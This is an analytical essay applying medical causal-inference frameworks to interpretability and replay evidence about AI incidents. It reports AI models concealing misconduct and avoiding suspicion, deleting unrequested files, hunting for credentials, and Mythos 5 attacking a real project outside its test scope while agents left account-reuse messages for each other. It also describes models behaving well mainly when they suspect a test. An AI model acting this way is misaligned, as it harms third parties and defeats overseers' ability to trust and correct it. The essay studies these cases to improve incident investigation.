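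In the invented case of the deleted logs, an authorised deletion of old logs would make a good negative control, because the agent would use the same commands but have nothing to hide. If the concealment feature were just as active, it would probably be responding to deletion rather than concealment. As a second control, researchers could amplify the feature during an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, to see whether the intervention makes the model worse at everything. A mislabelled feature has a good chance of failing one of these tests, so they are much more discriminating than specificity in its original form.

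Temporality is the requirement that a cause come before its effect. Hill asked whether a particular diet leads to a disease or the early stages of the disease lead people to the diet. Columbia University's teaching page *Problems with using criteria for casual inference* reports that temporality is thought to be the only true causal criterion but can be difficult to establish. In a language model, temporality is easy to establish but provides very little evidence of causation, because activity in an earlier layer always precedes the output word, whether or not it influenced that word.

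The order of events is more informative over a longer stretch of text. An agent reads its own earlier output, so a feature that is active during a deletion may be responding to a plan the agent wrote fifty lines earlier. Investigators need to know whether the feature was active before the plan appeared. Anthropic ran a similar check on destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. It compared the turns just before a destructive command with turns from otherwise similar transcripts, taken before the model stopped to think. Vectors for positive emotions were more active before the destructive commands. A feature that responds only to the act itself would fail this test, but one that responds to an earlier plan could still pass.

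### Gradient, plausibility and coherence

Hill's fifth viewpoint, the biological gradient, is that more exposure brings more disease. Hill gave annual lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors as 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those smoking 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15–24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. He said that a higher death rate among light smokers than among heavy ones would have weakened the case that smoking causes lung cancer, without necessarily destroying it.

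The nearest thing to a dose in a model is steering strength, and the gradient can change direction as steering gets stronger. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked. Anthropic replayed the episode while steering along a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model searched less and did the task by ordinary means. Moderate amplification also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the idea of the transgression and a negative connotation that dominates at high strength.

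So a simple gradient test can miss a feature that affects behaviour, or pass one that doesn't. Shimonovich and colleagues point out that a confounder can produce a gradient if it rises with the exposure. Steering avoids this problem because the researchers set the dose, but the damage it does to the model can also grow with the dose. In the experiments on evaluation awareness, a steering vector one-tenth the size of a typical activation was roughly the strongest that kept the output normal. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence only if steering in random directions at the same strength does not produce a similar one.

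Hill thought plausibility helpful but not essential, because it depends on the knowledge of the day. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who had ridiculed the idea that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from vermin. A claim about a labelled feature can seem plausible just because of the label. "A concealment feature caused concealment" sounds right even if the label is wrong. Real effects can also seem implausible. In Anthropic's experiments, steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer. The researchers suggested that negative emotions prompt the model to stop and think, but they found the result somewhat unexpected, and plausibility alone would probably have counted against it.

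Coherence requires that a causal claim not seriously conflict with what else is known. Hill noted, for example, that smoking and lung cancer had risen together over the previous generation. He did not treat missing laboratory evidence as a conflict, because arsenic can cause skin cancer in people although nobody had managed to show this in any other animal. Shimonovich and colleagues see little use for coherence, partly because it is hard to separate from plausibility.

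It can still catch some overstated claims. Suppose a report claimed that post-training had taught Mythos Preview to conceal its actions. Anthropic took transcripts of misconduct, cut them off just before the act, and had the versions of the model from before and after post-training continue them. Deception and concealment were modestly less common after post-training. This fits the claim poorly but doesn't refute it, because the earlier model's natural behaviour in such settings is hard to define. Passing the test counts for less than failing it, since rival explanations may fit the same facts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) urges interpretability researchers to consider what role uniqueness should play in explaining a network.

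### Experiment and analogy

Hill wrote that researchers could only occasionally appeal to experiment, but that experiment might give the strongest support for causation. For example, they could check whether an illness becomes less frequent after employers reduce the dust in a workshop.

Epidemiologists now often explain the value of experiments in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the exposure and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers therefore compare groups, and the comparison is fair only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the unexposed group would have had the same risk as the exposed group if it had also been exposed. Random assignment makes exchangeability likely, but in an observational study researchers have to argue for it.

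Of the nine viewpoints, experiment should carry the most weight for a model's internals. Researchers can easily create exchangeable groups by replaying a model's run, with and without an intervention, as many times as their compute allows. The two sets of runs are identical up to the intervention, so differences in the earlier text can't explain the result. Evidence from the other viewpoints is weaker mainly because it can't rule out that explanation.

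Anthropic's work on destructive actions makes a fairly strong case for general causation by combining steering with readings of the model's activity. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and steered the continuations with a large panel of candidate vectors. Besides the surprising effects of the emotion vectors, they found that vectors for traits such as "cautious" or "perfectionist" made destructive actions rarer. Activity in unsteered transcripts followed the same pattern. However, the researchers ran the tests on an earlier version of the model in which the problem was worse.

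Even a well-controlled experiment needs assumptions about the model. Joshi and colleagues list some that are common in interpretability research. Researchers who use activation patching assume that it does not activate dormant circuits and that the behaviour they measure reflects the property they care about. Those who attribute behaviour to single features assume that the features can't be split into simpler ones. A real effect may therefore come from something other than the named feature. A null result can also mislead. According to *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, neuroscientists have mostly disturbed one element at a time. If a network has several routes to the same behaviour, this can make a part that contributes to the behaviour seem to have no role.

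Hill's last viewpoint is analogy. Once doctors knew the harm thalidomide and rubella could do in pregnancy, Hill thought they should accept weaker evidence against another drug or viral disease. The precedents from Mythos Preview are less helpful because they are mixed. Emotion vectors changed the rate of destructive actions, inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness had little effect on deception, and amplifying the risky-code feature could suppress risky behaviour. By analogy, a concealment feature could well affect cover-ups, but it might make them rarer.

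### The nine viewpoints on one claim

In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic took the features active during the model's cover-ups as a sign that the model was aware of its deception. Transformer went further in a news article, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, writing that the model "chose" to break the rules anyway. A reader could easily conclude that the features caused the cover-ups, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. The table applies the nine viewpoints to that claim. It uses "concealment features" to mean features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

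| Viewpoint | Mark | Basis | Could a feature with no influence pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Untested | No reported comparison with matched runs or random directions | Yes, unless there are good controls |
| Consistency | Met, thinly | Such features fired in both episodes examined, and the verbalizer agreed | Yes |
| Specificity | Unmet | The strategic manipulation feature also fired when the model searched for grading files | Less easily, with negative controls |
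| Temporality | Met | Activity in the layer precedes each word | Yes, always |
| Gradient | Untested | No reported steering of these features in the cover-ups | Yes, unless random directions are compared |
| Plausibility | Met | The labels match the behaviour | Yes, easily |
| Coherence | Met | The model wrote about how to avoid looking suspicious | Yes |
| Experiment | Untested | No reported removal or amplification of these features in the cover-ups | Rarely, with good controls |
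| Analogy | Met | Other internal states changed other kinds of misconduct | Yes |

The mark for temporality leaves out useful detail. In one of the two episodes, the model wrote a database query that was accidentally too broad and saw an answer it had been told not to look up. Anthropic found no concerning features active when the model wrote the query. The features for cheating and privileged information became active only after the answer appeared, so they were not active all the time. But the features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model was already writing about how to make its answer look innocent. They may have caused that reasoning or been a response to it.

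### Adding up the marks

Meeting five of the nine viewpoints is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a feature with no influence on the cover-ups could have met the same five, and nobody has reported the experiment most likely to reveal this. *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* (Savitz, Pearce and Rothman, 2025) objects to scoring the items and summing them in this way, arguing that no algorithm can deliver a causal inference.

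Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complained that people cited the lecture almost exclusively as a source of criteria, even though Hill had said explicitly that rules could not settle questions of causation. The habit persists in milder forms. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a review published in August 2026, sets out to use the viewpoints as Hill intended, but it wrongly reports that he exempted temporality when he said that none of them was indispensable.

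Savitz, Pearce and Rothman recommend that researchers test rival explanations directly. Quantitative bias analysis estimates how much of an association a particular bias, such as confounding, could explain. Triangulation compares methods with different weaknesses and looks for informative disagreements. A causal explanation becomes more credible as rival explanations fail these tests. For the cover-ups, the obvious rival explanation is that the features respond to text about hiding things. Researchers could test this by giving the model similar text when it has done nothing wrong and measuring whether the features are just as active.

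This method is better than counting, but the list still helps investigators find gaps. Without it, a reader of the card could miss that strength, gradient and experiment were all untested for the cover-ups, because the labels and descriptions make a vivid story on their own. Shimonovich and colleagues' revisions also make the list more demanding, since investigators would judge strength against possible confounding and use negative controls in place of specificity. The revisions leave temporality unchanged, but investigators of language models should ask whether a feature was active before the model formed its plan, because any feature that affects the next word is active before that word.

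Two of Hill's other lessons matter even more for models than for patients. Phillips and Goodman stress his warning against relying on significance tests, since systematic error is often larger than random error. Researchers can replay a model ten thousand times and make random error tiny, but the replays won't correct a wrong label. Lesko and Fox (2025) note in *An evolved interpretation of Austin Bradford Hill's causal viewpoints* that Hill also wanted people to weigh evidence according to the policy choice it would inform. An association may be enough for a developer who wants to add a concealment feature to a monitor, where a mistake would cause some false alarms. But a developer who tells the public that the feature caused an incident, and that suppressing it has fixed the problem, should have done the experiment first.

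## How can tests on a model show what caused one particular incident?

Smoking causes lung cancer, but a smoker can also get lung cancer for some other reason. In Hill's figures for doctors, about 57 in every 100,000 light smokers died of the disease each year, compared with 7 in every 100,000 non-smokers. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 7 of those 57 deaths would probably have happened without smoking, but we can't tell from the figures which 7. Similarly, an investigator who knows the average effect of removing a feature from a model can't tell from that alone whether the feature caused a particular incident.

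### How doctors judge a single case

Doctors face this problem whenever a patient takes a drug and then falls ill. Even if the drug is known to cause rashes, an infection could have caused this patient's rash. Many countries' drug-safety centres grade such cases with the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It has four main categories.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After withdrawal of the drug | After re-exposure |
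|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Satisfactory result, if the test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Clinically reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | Not required |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation | Not required | Not required |

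The "certain" category also requires the event to be a specific and recognisable medical phenomenon. Two further categories cover cases that still need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

Withdrawal and re-exposure let doctors compare the same patient on and off a drug. If a rash fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they restart it, coincidence is a poor explanation. But a rash can also fade by itself, and doctors often can't justify restarting a drug that may have harmed the patient. Neither test is possible if the patient has died.

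Naranjo and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a score in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). The assessor answers ten questions, adding two points if the reaction began after the drug was given, two if it returned on re-exposure and two if it has no plausible alternative cause. Improvement after withdrawal adds one point, as does a reaction that varied with the dose. The assessor subtracts a point if, for example, the reaction also appeared with a placebo. Totals run from −4 to 13, with 9 or more counting as definite, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible and anything lower as doubtful. Despite the paper's title, a total doesn't correspond to any particular probability that the drug was responsible.

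The score made people agree more often. Two physicians and four pharmacists first judged 63 suspected reactions using only the category names, and pairs of them agreed on 38–63% of cases. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.21 and 0.40. When the same people used the score, they agreed on 83–92% of cases and kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. Unaided experts also agreed poorly in *Agreement of expert judgment in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Arimone and colleagues, 2005), where five senior experts judged 150 pairs of drugs and events and kappa was about 0.20.

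However, six people who apply the same points to the same medical record will tend to agree even if the points are badly chosen, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Belhekar and colleagues (2014) graded 913 suspected reactions with both Naranjo's score and the WHO-UMC categories, and kappa between the two methods was only about 0.45. Consistent raters can therefore reach different verdicts depending on which method they use.

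An investigator could answer most of Naranjo's questions about a feature. Ablating the feature would serve as withdrawal, restoring it as re-exposure, steering strength as the dose, and a random direction as the placebo. These tests would be less confounded than the medical ones, because a model keeps no memory of earlier replays. Replays also give rates instead of a single response, so the investigator would not need a points system.

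### The probability of necessity

In a single case, lawyers usually apply a "but for" test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In civil cases, the claimant generally has to show that, more likely than not, it would not have happened. Some American courts have turned this standard into a statistical rule for drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995, a federal appeals court required families who blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

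Tian and Pearl worked out the mathematics behind such rules in *Probabilities of causation* (2000). The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both in fact occurred. To see how rates can constrain it, sort all cases into four types:

- those that have the outcome with or without the exposure (a share A of the total);
- those that have it only with the exposure (C);
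- those that have it only without the exposure (B);
- those that never have it.

The outcome rate among the exposed is then A + C, and the rate among the unexposed is A + B. The probability of necessity is C / (A + C), the share of exposed cases with the outcome that needed the exposure. Nobody can observe C directly, because nobody sees the same case both ways. But C must be at least the difference between the two rates, and it can't exceed the share of cases that escape the outcome when unexposed. Dividing both limits by the rate among the exposed gives

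lower bound = (P(outcome | exposed) − P(outcome | unexposed)) / P(outcome | exposed)

upper bound = P(no outcome | unexposed) / P(outcome | exposed),

where a negative lower bound counts as 0 and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1.

For the light smokers, the lower bound is (57 − 7) / 57, or 88%. For a risk that exactly doubles, it is 50%, which is where the courts' rule comes from. Courts that apply the rule treat the lower bound as the probability of causation itself, which is correct only if the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone (B is zero). The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued for decades that courts misuse the figure, partly because an exposure can bring forward a disease that would have come later anyway. If a claimant's risk rose by 80%, that figure alone doesn't establish whether causation is probable or improbable.

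The bounds are also valid only if the exposure is unconfounded, as it tends to be under random assignment, and one case's exposure does not affect another's outcome. The result describes a typical member of the group, so it can be misleading if anything about the case under investigation is known to be unusual.

In the invented log-deletion example, 95 of 100 normal runs ended in deletion, compared with 80 of 100 runs with the concealment feature removed. The probability that the deletion would not have happened without the feature is therefore between 15/95 (16%) and 20/95 (21%).

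### Eighty-three per cent

The best available real incident for trying this is the attack on an open-source project in AISI's July tests. Mythos 5 had failed to break into its simulated target by the intended methods. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) recounts that the model noticed a machine on the simulated network regularly connecting to GitHub, and wrongly assumed that an unrelated project there was part of the system it had to breach.

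The replay figures from Kumari, 83% for Mythos 5 against 0–13% for three other models, come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October. The replays started from a point before the attack. If being Mythos 5 is the exposure and beginning the attack is the outcome, the lower bound against the most attack-prone of the three is

(0.83 − 0.13) / 0.83 ≈ 0.84.

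Compared with a model that never attacked, the lower bound is 100%. The upper bound is 100% in both cases. So if AISI had been running one of these other models at that point in the transcript, the attack would very probably not have begun.

This result is strong evidence for a disposition specific to Mythos 5, and unlike most results on model behaviour, it is about one incident. But it doesn't identify any internal component, because swapping in another model changes all the weights at once, along with whatever the developer did differently in training. The text before the replay point was also Mythos 5's own work, so the other models had to take over halfway through a plan that they might never have made and might be more likely to abandon.

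In the original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and the other models did so in 1 of 79. The same calculation on these runs gives a lower bound of 94%, which is higher than the 84% from the replays but much less trustworthy. AISI reported that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had. The faulty task prompts that AISI found in some runs could also confound the comparison if Mythos 5 received more than its share. In the replays, the researchers chose which model continued an identical transcript, so neither problem arises.

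Infobae reports a second set of replays in which Anthropic kept the same model but edited its working notes before the attack began, adding a warning that its actions could harm real people. The agent writes these notes to track its progress, so this was an intervention on text rather than on activations. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 began the attack fell from 83% to 13%. If the lack of a warning is the exposure, the lower bound is again 84%.

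So the attack probably needed Mythos 5, and it probably also needed the absence of a clear warning. The two figures add up to well over 100% because an incident can need more than one cause, as a fire needs both a spark and fuel. A probability of necessity is therefore not a share of the blame. Reporting only the first figure would make the incident look like a defect in the model, and reporting only the second would make it look like a gap in the instructions.

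### The choice of starting point

Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 voluntarily abandoned it in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. The probability that it continued because it lacked such evidence is between 3% and 5%, and even this small effect could be noise unless there were many replays. A warning before the attack had a much larger effect than this later evidence. Anthropic again attributed this to momentum, saying the model took its approach to be already validated because of its own progress notes.

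In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI started even closer to the act, using the transcript up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They had the model summarise its work so far, a routine step in long tasks called compaction. They edited the summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what was in scope.

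With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run even with sixteen. The missing evidence therefore seems not to have influenced the attack by this stage, although it did affect what the model said when asked. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

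The other models behaved much worse from this point. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested, including Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and actions was clear in just three models. But the attacks alone are enough to change the result for the model as a cause. If Mythos 5 attacks every time from this point and another model attacks half the time, both bounds are 50%, and the case for a disposition peculiar to Mythos 5 becomes much weaker.

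The two analyses don't contradict each other, because each takes everything before its starting point as given. A replay from just before the code submission holds fixed the decision to target a stranger's project, which may be the best evidence of what was wrong with the model. A replay from the beginning holds nothing fixed, but it may take many runs to produce the incident even once. Investigators should report results from several starting points and say how they chose them, because trying twenty points and publishing only the most striking one is the same mistake as citing one alarming feature out of a hundred.

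### Changing something inside the model

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that their evidence supports "motivated reasoning" as a description of what Mythos 5 did. They listed 15 clearly invalid justifications, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. One was that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers routinely use such files. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is hard to explain as ordinary carelessness.

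It is still unclear whether the reasoning produced the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Perhaps the same disposition leads to the attack with or without such reasoning, and only sometimes produces a bad argument first.

To test an internal cause, researchers would have to replay the incident with an internal state changed but the text kept the same. Suppose they had found a feature that seemed to represent the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They could run the model from the same point 300 times unchanged, 300 times with the feature removed, and 300 times with a random direction of the same size removed. If the model attacked in 25% of the runs with the feature removed and 83% of the runs in each of the other two sets (these numbers are invented), the probability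 that the attack would not have happened without the feature would be between 70% and 90%. The exposure would now be one component of one model, with its training, prompt and earlier steps held constant.

That would be enough to justify "because" in an incident report, with a probability attached, but it would not prove that the feature's label is accurate. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under a different internal state remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For an agent, part of the difficulty is that random draws pick the model's words. Researchers could repeat the draws from the original run, but after the first changed word, those draws would be choosing from different options. Replays instead produce many runs that share the original run's history, and the probability of necessity describes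 those replays rather than the original run.

The result could also be too low. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither passes the "but for" test, although both reached the house. American courts have sometimes dealt with such cases by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor. Models also have backup routes, as Munigety's test sentences showed, so a feature that drove the attack could score near zero because another would have taken over without it. Researchers who get a low figure should therefore try removing suspected features together as well as separately.

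### Small numbers, simulated worlds and missing models

Even if a handful of replays produces no attacks, the true attack rate may be above zero. If the true chance of an attack is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replays is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With no attacks in 30 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. At a true rate of 10%, the lower bound for Mythos 5 against such a model would be 88% instead of 100%. Small counts above zero give equally imprecise estimates. Three attacks in 25 runs is a rate of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%.

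More replays won't fix an unrealistic environment. AISI couldn't let Mythos 5 attack the same maintainer again, so it used another program to simulate the replies from the model's tools, using information from the original transcripts. Models sometimes recognise such simulations. GPT-6 Astra did so too often for Järviniemi and colleagues to trust the results, so they left it out of these comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers think may partly explain its good behaviour.

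A comparison model that behaves well only when it suspects a test makes the lower bound too high. Suppose this model attacked in none of the replays but would have attacked 40% of the time in the real setting. The true lower bound would be 52%, and more replays in the same simulator would not reveal this. Awareness of a test can also raise the attack rate, if a model attacks more freely because it correctly believes that nobody will get hurt. Researchers can at least compare attack rates in replays with and without signs of awareness, although a model may be aware without writing it down.

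All these tests also require access to the model. AISI could read full chains of thought and switch off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it worked closely with Anthropic, so the two analyses are not entirely independent. It is also giving METR the transcripts and access needed for a separate review. Most outsiders have less access. Anthropic released the transcript of the earlier PyPI incident so that others could build on its analysis, but only selected organisations can use Mythos 5. Anyone else can replay the transcript with other models, which gives the rate among the unexposed but not the rate for Mythos 5 to compare it with. Interventions on activations require even more access, because the researcher must be able to change the model's computation as it runs. Nobody can run replays on a model that its developer has made inaccessible, as OpenAI had done before METR's investigation.

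## Can interpretability evidence be graded as medical evidence is?

Replays can show what influenced one incident, but an investigator who blames a feature will usually also rely on earlier research into what that feature does. Readers then need to know how far to trust that research. Medical panels face the same problem when they decide whether to recommend a treatment, and many rate the evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

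### How GRADE works

Raters choose an outcome, such as death within a year of starting a treatment, and gather all the studies that measured it. They then rate the certainty of this evidence at one of four levels. *Association of incident dialysis modality with mortality*, the protocol for a review of kidney dialysis, defines the levels by what further research would probably do:

- **High:** further research is very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate.
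- **Moderate:** further research is likely to affect our confidence and may change the estimate.
- **Low:** further research is very likely to affect our confidence and is likely to change the estimate.
- **Very low:** any estimate is very uncertain.

The starting level depends on how researchers designed the studies. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies start at low, because people who chose a treatment may differ from those who didn't. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is very serious:

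- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws, such as assessors who knew which patients had taken the drug.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones the panel cares about.
- **Imprecision:** the margin of error is too wide to support a decision.
- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished.

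In its account of the method, *Alcohol Consumption and Risk of Fractures* lists three things that can raise a rating: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and confounding that would have hidden the effect. For example, if the treated patients started out sicker and still did better, the treatment probably works even better than the figures suggest.

A grade describes how far to trust an estimate, and it depends little on the estimate's size. *Efficacy and Evidence Certainty of High‐Frequency rTMS for Cognitive Impairment* reviews trials of magnetic brain stimulation. In one analysis, stimulation improved overall cognition by 1.64 standard deviations, a very large effect, but the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence very low because the results varied widely and they suspected bias. Another analysis found an improvement of only 0.16 standard deviations, and they rated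 its certainty moderate. Of the 54 outcomes they assessed, they rated only one high and 22 very low.

GRADE helps raters agree. In a study by Mustafa and colleagues (2013), trained raters judged the same evidence first by overall impression and then with GRADE, and they agreed much more when they used GRADE. But as with Naranjo's score for drug reactions, raters can agree and still be wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested whether grades from a version of GRADE used by American review centres predict which estimates hold up as more evidence arrives. The grades predicted this poorly, since estimates with high grades held up less often than expected and those with low grades more often. A GRADE rating is therefore more useful as a record of what the raters checked than as a forecast of whether an estimate will hold up.

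### Rating an effect and rating a mechanism

GRADE rates estimates of effects. In the invented case of the deleted logs, raters could grade the estimate that removing the feature cuts deletions from 95% of runs to 80%. The claims that the feature represents concealment and that the model deletes logs through it are about mechanism, and they contain no estimate that further research could revise.

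*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Once researchers have fixed the model, the behaviour and the intervention, the effect of changing a component has one correct value. But a large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is in that component, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. A study can therefore deserve a high grade for the effect it measured and a low one for the mechanism it proposes.

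Some medical schemes do rate evidence about mechanisms. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Its working groups assess studies of cancer in people and animals, as well as evidence about biological mechanisms. They rate the mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate, and organise it using a list of properties that known carcinogens tend to have, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation.

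Mechanistic evidence can change how a substance is classified. In 2023 an IARC working group put PFOA, a chemical that was used in making non-stick coatings, in its highest category even though the evidence of cancer in people was limited. It did so because the animal evidence was sufficient and there was strong evidence that exposed people showed some of the listed properties. Mechanistic evidence can also support a lower classification, if it shows that a substance causes tumours in animals by a route that doesn't exist in people.

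*Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen et al., 2018) sets out a more general approach. It argues that establishing a causal claim normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism that could account for it, and that reviewers should assess the evidence for each explicitly. This approach would transfer to AI more easily than IARC's, because IARC's list is based on experience with many known carcinogens and there is no comparable set of confirmed internal causes of AI misbehaviour.

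### Claims that go further than the methods

Before grading a study, raters have to work out what it claims, which can be hard in interpretability. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of each claim's wording on Pearl's ladder with the level of the method behind it. They found that 53.5% of the claims were worded too strongly for the method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically because the researchers had intervened on a component and then described it as "the circuit" for a task. Another 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high, such as when researchers trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere.

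Language models coded the claims, and the result depends heavily on which model was used. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main annotations with human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from a fixed set of instructions. The share they marked as too strong ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 marked 42% this time, almost 12 points lower than in the main annotations. The models' agreement on the level of the wording also fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

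The coding rules are debatable too. In the instructions to the models, "encodes" is a claim at the top level of the ladder, but in the paper's checklist for researchers, "X encodes Y" is an example of an association. Many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the information. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that were too strong only because of conventional phrases like this, the figure fell to 47%. They warn against citing their result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. But it does show that a grader should restate a claim in terms of what the researchers measured before rating it.

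*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, by Lin and Liu, examines whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. A good test score doesn't show that those assumptions hold. One person coded ten prominent papers. None had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None ran a test that could have proved an assumption false.

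Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again reported that none had such a section. This second result is very weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections a paper contains. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, despite its single coder and hand-picked sample. The larger audit is more useful for showing how papers support causal claims in their abstracts. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 abstracts, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements, offered a performance score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind the claim.

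### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result in BERT, an older language model. They replaced its trained weights with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The probe did detect real information, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. But this network had learned nothing about film reviews, so the probe's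 success was not evidence of a learned sentiment mechanism. They recommend also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. In their own probing experiments, this removed some of the false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

They call this test a very low bar, because an explanation can pass it and still be one of many that fit. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation predicts the same observations. If θ stands for an explanation and P(θ) for the observations it predicts, the requirement is

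θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P(θ₁) ≠ P(θ₂).

Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true. The two procedures give the same output for every input, so no test of the network's behaviour can show which one it uses.

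Looking inside the network doesn't always settle the question. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks that had learned simple logical functions like this one and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed the usual causal tests. It isn't clear how often this happens in large language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. But large models have backup routes, so a researcher could find one route to a behaviour, show that it works, and report it as the mechanism.

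None of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating covers the possibility that another explanation fits equally well. More data would give a more precise estimate of how well the first explanation works, but would not reveal the other. Claims that something is *the* mechanism therefore need an extra criterion, which we can call uniqueness: whether the researchers looked for other explanations that fit equally well, and what they found.

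### A proposal to audit interpretability

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites GRADE as a precedent for the auditing system it calls for. Its motivating example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a type of abstract arithmetic. A third paper later found that both were partly right.

A proposed public platform would let researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Good practices would gradually become guidelines, and software would track which assumptions each claim depends on. If somebody showed that an assumption was false, the software would lower the claim's rating and alert the people following that claim. This could keep grades up to date in a field that changes quickly, but so far the platform is only a proposal and has no community of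 users.

The paper also sketches letter grades for only one property of a circuit, its minimality, meaning that researchers can't remove any part without making the circuit perform worse. Software would combine evidence, such as how much performance drops when each connection is removed, into a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the grades run from A to E, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. An A would mean that the circuit has almost no spare parts. It wouldn't mean that the explanation is correct or unique, because a second circuit with no spare parts might do the same job.

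Lan and colleagues built a small tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for each item on a checklist. They tried it on a toy explanation of the circuit behind the task in Munigety's experiment, continuing a sentence with the right person's name. The explanation passed eight of ten items. It failed the other two because it contained no evidence of repeating the analysis from different random starting points, or of exploring alternatives when two parts of the circuit seemed equally dispensable.

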